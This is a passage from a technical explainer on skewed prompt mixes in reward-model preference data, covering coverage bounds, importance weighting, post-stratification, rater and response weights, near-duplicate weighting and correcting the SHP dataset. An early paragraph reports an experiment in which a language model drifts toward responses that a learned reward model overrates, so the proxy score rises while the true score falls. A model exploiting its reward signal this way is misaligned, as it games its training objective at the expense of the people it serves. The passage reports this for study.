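The ranges are 95% confidence intervals from three training runs. Reward models trained on real prompts did slightly but clearly better on further real prompts from the same source. On AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 prompts, those trained on generated prompts did slightly better, although the intervals overlap. So neither training set was better in general, and the choice between them mattered most when the test prompts matched one of them.

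The effect may be this small partly because the starting model had already trained on real prompts. The researchers also treated the large reward model's scores as the truth, so the experiment could not test the main worry about reward models, which is that they make mistakes on unfamiliar prompts.

In another experiment, Sun and colleagues trained a new reward model on the preference pairs and used it in place of the large one. The language model now wrote new responses throughout training, and the reward model scored them. This method reached a win rate of 78.6% on real test prompts with the large reward model, but only 57.3% with the new one. As training went on, the new model's scores kept rising while the large model's scores fell.

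The training and test prompts came from the same collection, so a prompt shift can't explain this failure. The language model had moved towards responses that the new reward model overrated. Some of the 21-point gap would exist even without this change in responses, because the new reward model was an imperfect copy. But a reward model can still fail during training even if its builder gets the mix of prompts exactly right.

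Neither these two experiments nor the comparisons between datasets involved chaining, except that SHP-2 may contain chained posts. To isolate the effect of chaining, a researcher could draw two sets of posts of the same size from a complete forum archive, one by chaining from top posts and the other at random. The researcher would then apply the same labelling rules to both sets, train a reward model on each, and test both models on further random posts.

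### How far error can grow outside the training data

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive a limit on how much a reward model's error can grow when it has to score different prompts and responses from those it trained on. Let e be the difference between the model's score for a response and the true reward, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Let q be the probability of a particular prompt and response in the training data, and p its probability in use. The average error in use is then

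Σ p e = Σ q × (p/q) × e.

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a standard result about averages of products, limits the size of this sum to

√(Σ q (p/q)²) × √(Σ q e²).

The first factor, the coverage coefficient, measures how much the error can grow between training and use. It equals √(1 + χ²), where χ² = Σ (p − q)²/q is the chi-squared divergence of the use distribution p from the training distribution q. If the two distributions are identical, χ² is 0 and the coefficient is 1. The second factor is the typical size (root mean square) of the error on the training distribution.

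Suppose that half of users' prompts are about health and half are about programming, and that the responses to each kind of prompt are the same in training and in use.

| Health prompts in the training data | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.67 |
| 1% | 5.03 |
| None | No limit |

With 10% health prompts and a typical training error of 0.1, the average error in use can be at most 0.17. It reaches this limit only if the error is 0.30 on the rare health prompts and 0.03 on the programming prompts. If the error is 0.1 on both subjects, the average in use is also 0.1, despite the skew. The formula is consistent with the length example, where skew did serious damage only when the model made its mistakes on the rare prompts.

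Tang and colleagues also split the coefficient into a factor for prompts and a factor for responses, and show that it is no larger than their product. If the prompt factor is 1.67 and the response factor is 3, the error could grow up to fivefold. Correcting the mix of prompts would reduce this limit to threefold. The response factor generally grows as training changes what the language model writes. This kind of shift appeared in Sun and colleagues' second experiment.

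A developer can't calculate this limit from a preference dataset alone because it depends on the error relative to the true reward, which, as Tang and colleagues note, pairwise labels don't usually reveal. The limit can also be far too pessimistic. A dataset with only mathematics questions has no coverage of cooking or poetry, so the theory gives no guarantee for those subjects. Yet the reward model trained on StackExchange's mathematics board judged general conversations as well as one trained on the whole site. The formula only compares probabilities, so it doesn't account for what a model can learn from one subject about another.

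If the builder of a chained dataset always searches from the same top posts, most posts in the forum have no chance of inclusion, and the formula's coefficient has no limit. Comparing the shares of broad subjects instead would usually give a finite coefficient, but it could be falsely reassuring. A dataset might contain the right share of medical questions, giving a coefficient of 1, and still include only those that thousands of readers found interesting.

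## What reweighting can and cannot correct in preference data

If a preference dataset has the wrong mix of prompts, a developer can give some records more weight than others during training, much as survey researchers weight people by the inverse of their inclusion probability. This can correct the proportions of the prompts the dataset contains, but it loses some precision, and the developer has to know what the proportions should be.

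### Importance weights and post-stratification

Let q be a prompt's share of the training data and p its share of the target population. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each record by w = p/q, so the reward model minimises

L = −(1/n) Σ wᵢ log σ(r(xᵢ,aᵢ) − r(xᵢ,bᵢ)).

Reweighting multiplies each prompt's loss by p/q, where p is the prompt's share of the target population and q is its share of the collected records. On average, the prompt then contributes q × (p/q) = p times its loss, as it would if the records came from the target population. This assumes that each prompt would have the same kinds of responses and judgments in the dataset and the target population.

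Developers rarely know p and q for individual prompts, so they have to weight groups of prompts, such as topics. A group's weight is its share of the target population divided by its share of the dataset. Survey statisticians call this post-stratification. *Optimal Representative Sample Weighting* (Barratt, Angeris and Boyd, 2020) gives the example of a sample of four women and six men that should be half female. Each woman gets a weight of 0.125 and each man 0.083, so each group's weights add up to one half.

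The number of groups grows quickly with the number of characteristics. Ten topics and five languages make 50 combinations, and a developer may not know the target share of each one. Raking, a method that many public pollsters use, needs only the target share of each topic and each language. It adjusts the weights to match the topic shares, then the language shares, and repeats until both match.

### The cost of an even mix

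In the earlier length example, people preferred longer responses on 90% of the training prompts and shorter ones on the other 10%. A reward model with a single coefficient learned to add 0.66 points for every 100 extra words. Suppose that the two kinds of prompt are equally common among users. The weights are then 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for the common prompts and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the rare ones. In the weighted data, the longer response wins

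0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5

of the comparisons, so the coefficient becomes ln(0.5/0.5) = 0.

When responses differ only in length, the reweighted model agrees with people no more often than the original did. The original agreed with them on 70% of one half of users' prompts and 30% of the other, or 50% overall, and a model that ignores length has to guess, which also gives 50%. Reweighting does improve the model's judgment of responses that also differ in quality, because a worse answer no longer gains points for being longer. It can fit the best single rule for the target population, but learning a separate rule for each half of the prompts requires a model flexible enough to hold both.

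The weights also make the estimate less precise, because it now depends heavily on a few records. A formula by the survey statistician Leslie Kish gives the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted records that would be as precise:

(Σw)² / Σw².

Of 1,000 records, 900 have a weight of 0.56 and 100 have a weight of 5. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 2,778, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000/2,778 = 360. The formula assumes that the records are independent and equally variable. The developer could also get an even mix by discarding 800 of the common records, but that would leave only 200 records.

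Barratt and colleagues allow users to limit how far any weight can depart from equal weighting. A limit makes the mix less accurate but preserves more of the effective sample size. In the length example, different limits on the weight of the rare prompts have these effects:

| Weight of rare prompts | Weight of common prompts | Rare share after weighting | Coefficient | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
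| 1 | 1 | 10% | 0.66 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 20% | 0.49 | 900 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 30% | 0.32 | 692 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 50% | 0 | 360 |

Doubling the weight of the rare prompts removes a quarter of the error in the coefficient and reduces the effective sample size by only a tenth. The last step, raising the weight from 3 to 5, removes almost half of the remaining effective sample size. If a developer isn't sure about the target shares, a moderate limit on the weights is probably sensible.

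### Prompts with no chance of selection

Reweighting can only adjust records that are in the dataset. If a kind of prompt has no chance of entering the dataset, q is zero and the weight p/q is undefined. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, state the usual condition that anything that can occur in the target population must also be able to occur in the training data.

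Suppose searches from the top posts can reach half of a forum's questions. People prefer the longer answer 70% of the time on those questions and 50% of the time on the rest, so the true figure for the forum is 60%. If the rate is 70% on every reachable question, any weighting of those questions gives 70%.

Post-stratification can conceal gaps within a category. If a dataset's medical questions are all about bizarre injuries, giving them more weight can produce the right share of medical questions, but the dataset will still have none about common complaints such as sore throats.

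Weights could improve most of the estimates from the Ugandan survey of household heads because its sample included some of the young and wealthy men it underrepresented.

Adding a few records of a missing kind makes the weights finite, but they may still be too large to be useful. If a kind of prompt should make up half the data but appears in only 10 of 1,000 records, each of those 10 gets a weight of 50, and the effective sample size is about 40.

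### Chat logs as targets

For a general chatbot, an obvious target is the mix of requests people send to chatbots. Developers who don't run a chatbot have to use published data, and each source has its own selection bias.

OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, draws on the broadest user base. It classified a sample of conversations from a service with about 700 million weekly users. Nearly 80% of use fell under practical guidance, writing or seeking information, and only about 4% of messages concerned computer programming. OpenAI published summary statistics but not the conversations.

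WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M each contain roughly a million conversations that anyone can read. According to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, both collections skew towards technical users because their users chose an unusual interface over an ordinary chatbot. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) sorted 295,000 conversations, apparently from LMSYS-Chat-1M, into broad categories. About 132,000 (45%) were knowledge questions, 53,000 (18%) were about coding, and 9,000 (3%) were roleplay.

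The share of coding is therefore more than four times as high as in OpenAI's study. Some of this gap may come from different definitions, and from one study counting conversations while the other counted messages. The gap is still large enough to determine whether a correction raises or lowers the weight of coding. Coding makes up 12.4% of the TuluDPO preference dataset, so a developer would give each coding record a weight of 1.45 to match the 18%, or about 0.3 to match the 4%.

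*ShareChat* (2025) collected conversations that users of five chatbots had shared publicly. One of its analyses covers about 142,000 conversations, of which 101,989 are from ChatGPT and only 946 from Claude. People probably share conversations that turned out to be funny, impressive or useful to others, so a sample of shared conversations could have the same bias towards interesting questions as a list of top posts.

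The newest source avoids that problem by asking people for their complete histories. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate theirs, a total of 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. Personal use accounted for 55–64% of conversations in every country, and coursework was about as common as work. The participants came from Clickworker, a website for paid online tasks. Two thirds were men, and many were students. The researchers expect work-related use to make up a smaller share in this sample than it would among office workers.

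| Source | Size | Who or what it overrepresents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 study | Sample from about 700 million weekly users | Users of one product |
| WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M | About a million conversations each | Technical users |
| *ShareChat* | About 142,000 conversations | Conversations worth sharing |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | 202,590 conversations | Online gig workers in four countries |

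OpenAI's study is probably the best starting point for a general chatbot, even without the conversations, because post-stratification needs only each category's share. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used OpenAI's published category definitions and instructions to classify their own data, and a developer could do the same with the prompts in a preference dataset. But the 24 categories are broad. Questions about symptoms and questions about religious practice can both count as practical guidance, so matching that category's share wouldn't ensure the right share of medical questions.

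The developer also has to decide whether the weighted data should represent conversations or people. A quarter of the donors had 15 conversations or fewer, and a quarter had 193 or more. If every conversation counts equally, someone with 193 has about 13 times as much influence as someone with 15. Equal weighting of conversations may be right for a company that wants to improve the average conversation, but less so for one that wants to serve its users equally.

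Old logs can also be misleading. Over about three years, the share of conversations in which the donors mainly expressed feelings or thoughts rose from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more in every country. Weights based on a log from 2023 would therefore give such conversations too little influence.

### Weighting raters

Most experiments with weights in preference learning have weighted the people who rate responses or the responses themselves. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) weighted the raters in PRISM, a preference dataset that includes raters' demographic details, to try to make them resemble American adults.

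The method comes from citizens' assemblies, which choose members by lottery subject to quotas. The lottery drew panels of 145 raters that matched the US population on seven characteristics, including age, religion and education. One language model then learned only from a single panel, while another learned from all the raters, with each rater weighted by their chance of being on a panel.

This method weights raters in proportion to their chance of entering a representative panel, whereas survey weighting divides by a person's chance of entering the sample already collected. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 raters belong to a group that should fill half of a 100-person panel. Each of them has a 50/100 = 0.5 chance of entering the panel, and each of the other raters has a 50/900 = 0.056 chance. Each rater in the first group therefore gets nine times the weight of each rater in the second, the same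 ratio as between the weights of 5 and 0.56 in the length example.

To test the models, Sana and colleagues used 75 principles that a broadly representative group of about 1,000 Americans had helped to write. They generated 40 questions for each principle and had GPT-5.2, a language model, rank the answers. These are the results for the largest model, which had eight billion parameters:

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
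|---|---|---|
| Weighted raters against all raters unweighted | 52.0% | 50.6–53.4% |
| Single panel against all raters unweighted | 61.8% | 60.2–63.4% |
| Single panel against PRISM's own US sample | 57.6% | 56.1–59.2% |

The weights helped only slightly, and some of the gain may have come from equalizing the raters' influence rather than from the lottery probabilities. The weighted version gave all raters the same total influence before applying those probabilities. The unweighted version counted every pair equally, so raters who judged more pairs had more influence.

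The single panel's large advantage over the weights is surprising, because the two methods minimise the same loss when averaged over all the panels that the lottery could produce. But the researchers trained on only one panel, which may have been a lucky draw. They also gave every model the same number of training steps, so they used each of the panel's 5,737 pairs about 20 times and each of the full set's 57,750 pairs only about twice. When they shortened the panel model's training so that its parameters changed about as much as the others', the ranking of the models stayed the same.

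The panel also shows that weights match only the characteristics a researcher includes. Country was not one of the seven, and only 56 of the panel's 145 members were in the United States. A dataset weighted by topic could still have the wrong mix of languages or difficulty levels.

### Weighting responses

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses weights to correct for the change in a language model's responses during reinforcement learning.

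The method retrains the reward model on the original pairs, but gives more weight to pairs whose responses the current language model is more likely to write than the original model was. Each response's weight is its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the original one, and a pair's weight is the product of its two response weights. If the current model is three times as likely as the original to write one response and twice as likely to write the other, the pair gets a weight of 6. The distribution of prompts is the same for both models, so the prompt probabilities cancel and the weights don't change the mix of prompts.

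Importance weighting requires every item to have a nonzero chance of selection. This is easier to satisfy for responses than for prompts because a language model assigns every possible response some probability, however small. Ackermann and colleagues also know the exact selection probabilities, whereas the builder of a chained dataset does not.

The experiments covered summarising Reddit posts and answering general requests. A large reward model, in place of human judges, compared each summary or answer with a reference. The table shows how often the trained models' outputs won these comparisons, using the version of the method that retrained the reward model twice.

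| Task and language model | Standard training | With retrained reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| General requests, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| General requests, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

These are substantial gains, but the weights probably explain only a small part of them. Raw probability ratios for whole responses can be enormous, so the researchers capped each pair's ratio at 10 and then raised it to the power of 0.001. The largest possible weight was 10^0.001, or 1.0023. Even a pair whose probability fell by a factor of a trillion would have a weight of 0.97. In a separate test, exponents of up to 0.03, which allow much larger differences in weight, did no better than 0.001.

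Another change to the training had a larger effect. Reinforcement learning normally includes a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. Ackermann and colleagues instead measured the distance from the model as it was when they last retrained the reward model. In a single-run test with Pythia 1B, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The remaining 4.2 points could come from the weights or simply from retraining the reward model, because the test didn't include a reward model retrained with equal weights.

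The same paper proves an upper bound on the reward model's error that grows in proportion to the largest weight. This bound is consistent with the loss of effective sample size in the length example, and it explains why the paper accepts some bias in exchange for smaller weights.

### How long training can cancel the weights

Even correct weights may have little effect on a large neural network trained for long enough. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 photographs of each. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones.

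They found the same pattern when they trained BERT, a language model, to recognise whether two sentences had the same meaning. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the experiment with cats and dogs and found that the effect of the weights had disappeared by about epoch 230.

The explanation lies in the loss function, which has the same form as the one for reward models. If the chosen response in a record leads by m points, the record's influence on the next update is proportional to w(1 − σ(m)), where w is the record's weight and σ is the logistic function. This is close to we^(−m) when the lead is large. A record with nine times the normal weight therefore has the same influence as an ordinary one once its lead is ln 9 = 2.2 points larger. An extra 2.2 points changes the scores a lot if typical leads are a point or two.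 But a network that can fit every record will keep increasing its leads, and when they reach 50 points, the extra 2.2 hardly matters. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) develops a formal theory of this effect.

The model in the length example is different because it can't fit every record. It has one coefficient, and people disagree with any fixed rule about length on at least 30% of each kind of prompt. It has to accept some errors to avoid others, and the weights permanently change which ones it accepts. A large reward model could instead memorise the exceptions. When Byrd and Lipton mislabelled 5% of their training images, the network learned the wrong labels too, and the weights still had little effect.

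This is probably a minor problem for most reward models, because developers usually make only a few passes through the data. BERT needed more than 100 epochs for the effect of extreme weights to settle, but people typically train it for three or four. However, this is an inference from experiments on classifiers, not reward models.

Model size may also matter. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) summarises earlier research as showing that weights affect larger models less than smaller ones. Sana and colleagues found the opposite for their rater weights, which had twice the advantage at eight billion parameters as at one billion. The two findings are compatible if larger models can fit all their training data sooner, since Sana and colleagues stopped training after two epochs.

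Vo also tested a change in the inputs, which is closer to the problem of skewed prompts. The task was to tell animals from vehicles when the proportions of cats to dogs, or cars to trucks, differed between training and testing. Reweighting made almost no difference. But even a network trained on the right proportions was only about 50% accurate on new images, no better than guessing, so the test couldn't have detected a benefit.

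### Regularization, early stopping and other remedies

One remedy is L2 regularization, which keeps the leads from growing without limit by penalising large parameters. It restored some of the weights' effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, didn't restore any. Byrd and Lipton were uneasy about relying on L2 regularization because the strength of the correction then depends on a setting unrelated to the target population. Vo found that L2 regularization restored some of the effect with balanced classes but made no difference with imbalanced ones.

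Another option is to reweight the data and stop training early. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network to recognise four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. Without weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, but the two rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it had improved evenly on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training ends with the same solution with or without weights, but weights allow the network to learn common and rare classes at about the same speed. The weights therefore help only if the developer stops early.

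Wang and colleagues argued that the loss function is the real problem and proposed one that falls more slowly, roughly like 1/m for large leads. The influence of a record with weight w is then proportional to w/m². A weight of 9 offsets a lead three times as large, however large the leads become, so the weight's effect doesn't fade. On two image datasets, models trained with weights and their loss were up to nine percentage points more accurate than models trained with weights and the usual loss. They haven't shown that it works for reward models, where it would have the drawback that a difference in scores no longer translates directly into a probability under the Bradley-Terry formula.

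A simpler alternative is to leave out some of the common records. Byrd and Lipton found that removing images of one class did have a lasting effect on the network, and Wang and colleagues found that training on a balanced subset was a strong baseline. In the length example, this would leave 200 of the 1,000 records, whereas weighting would give an effective sample size of 360. But the larger effective sample helps only if the model still responds to the weights at the end of training. This could also help explain why Sana and colleagues' single panel did better than their weights.

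Weights are more reliable for testing than for training, because a weighted average of test results doesn't depend on how a network learns. SHP's makers report the SteamSHP models' accuracy for each subreddit, so a developer who expects equal numbers of legal and baking questions can average the 80% on legaladvice and the 67% on askbaking to get 73.5%. Weighted results can also help a developer decide when to stop training. Wang and colleagues kept the version of each network with the best weighted accuracy on held-out data.

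### Weights for near-duplicates

Merging datasets and chaining can both produce many versions of the same prompt. Exact copies are easy to remove, but removing near-duplicates requires deciding how similar two prompts can be before one is removed. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) propose giving near-duplicates less weight instead.

Their method represents each alternative, such as a response or a question with its answer, as a point in a space where similar alternatives are close together. An alternative's weight is the fraction of the space that is closer to it than to any other alternative in the dataset. In a square with sides of length 1, suppose that the dataset has points at three corners. Adding a fourth point next to one of them changes the weights as follows:

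| Point | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the near-duplicate | | 0.395 |

The two similar points together have a weight of 0.42, only slightly more than the original point had alone. With equal weights, their share would have risen from a third to a half.

Procaccia and colleagues proved that a reward model fitted in the standard way can change substantially when someone adds a near-duplicate, and that their weighted version changes little if the duplicate is close enough. They illustrated this with descriptions of Paris, written and judged by a language model. With standard training, descriptions about romance scored highest until the researchers added near-duplicates, and then descriptions about art did. With their weights, the scores hardly changed. They designed the example to show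 the problem, and they acknowledge that it doesn't show how common such duplicates are in practice.

The same weights could be applied to prompts, but like the Vendi score, they favour even coverage regardless of what people actually ask. They are therefore suited to correcting duplicates that come from how a dataset was built, not repetition in a log of real requests.

The method's treatment of gaps in a dataset is also questionable. It gives a high weight to a prompt at the edge of a large empty region because that prompt is the nearest one to everything in the region. In a dataset chained from popular posts, some popular questions would therefore represent all the ordinary ones that the searches missed, even if people want quite different answers to the ordinary ones.

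### Correcting SHP layer by layer

SHP has several layers of selection, and weights can correct only some of them. In the table, the target population is all the questions in the 18 subreddits, except in the row on missing subjects.

| Layer | Can weights correct it? | What a user would need |
|---|---|---|
| Busy posts supply more pairs | Yes | Post IDs, which are in the data |
| Subreddits have unequal shares | Yes | Subreddit names, which are in the data, and target shares |
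| Posts with high scores are too common | Partly | Scores for these posts and for a random sample |
| Some posts match many searches | Yes, among the posts reached | Query records, which the makers didn't publish |
| Posts with fewer than 10 points are missing | No | New posts |
| Posts that no search returned are missing | No | New posts |
| Whole subjects are missing | No | Other forums or other kinds of data |
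| Pairs are missing if the earlier comment scored higher | No | Complete threads |
| Voters could see the scores | No | New judgments |

To stop posts with many pairs from dominating, a user can divide each pair's weight by the number of pairs from the same post. In the invented subreddit from the SHP section, this reduces the top posts' share of the total weight from 59% to 13%, which is their share of the posts. By Kish's formula, the effective sample size falls from 47,500 pairs to about 25,500. The real loss would be smaller, because the 28 pairs from each top post overlap heavily and so carry less information than 28 independent pairs.

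To give the 18 subreddits equal shares, a user would weight each pair from askengineers by 0.34 and each pair from asksocialscience by 7.0. Based on the published counts, this would reduce the effective sample size from 385,563 pairs to about 151,000. That is still a large dataset, but the original 3,041 pairs from asksocialscience would still have to represent its whole subject. Equal shares are only an example, and a user would need a reason to choose them.

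A chat log would be a more natural source of target shares for a general chatbot, but reweighting can't make SHP match one. Writing is among the three most common uses of ChatGPT, but SHP consists of questions posted to forums. It contains few if any requests to write something, and reweighting can't add more.

Reweighting can only partly correct the bias towards popular posts. SHP doesn't include post scores, but users could look them up by post ID and compare them with the scores in a complete archive of the same subreddits. They could then give more weight to posts with 10 to 50 points, for example, if SHP has too few of them. But most of SHP's less popular posts were included because they resembled a top post, so a dataset weighted to have the right distribution of scores would still lean towards the subjects of the top posts.

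Query records would help with that clustering, because users could give less weight to posts that many searches returned. Without any records, users could approximate the correction by giving less weight to posts with very similar text, as in the method for near-duplicates.

Reweighting can't correct for posts that fell below the 10-point cutoff or that no search returned, because the dataset contains none of them. These missing posts include ordinary questions that few people voted on, which may be a large part of what people ask. Lowering the cutoff wouldn't be enough, because a few votes are weak evidence of which answer readers preferred. Someone would have to draw a random sample of the missing posts and pay people to compare the answers. Even a few hundred comparisons could show whether a reward model trained on SHP does worse on ordinary questions, though training a new one would take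 many more.
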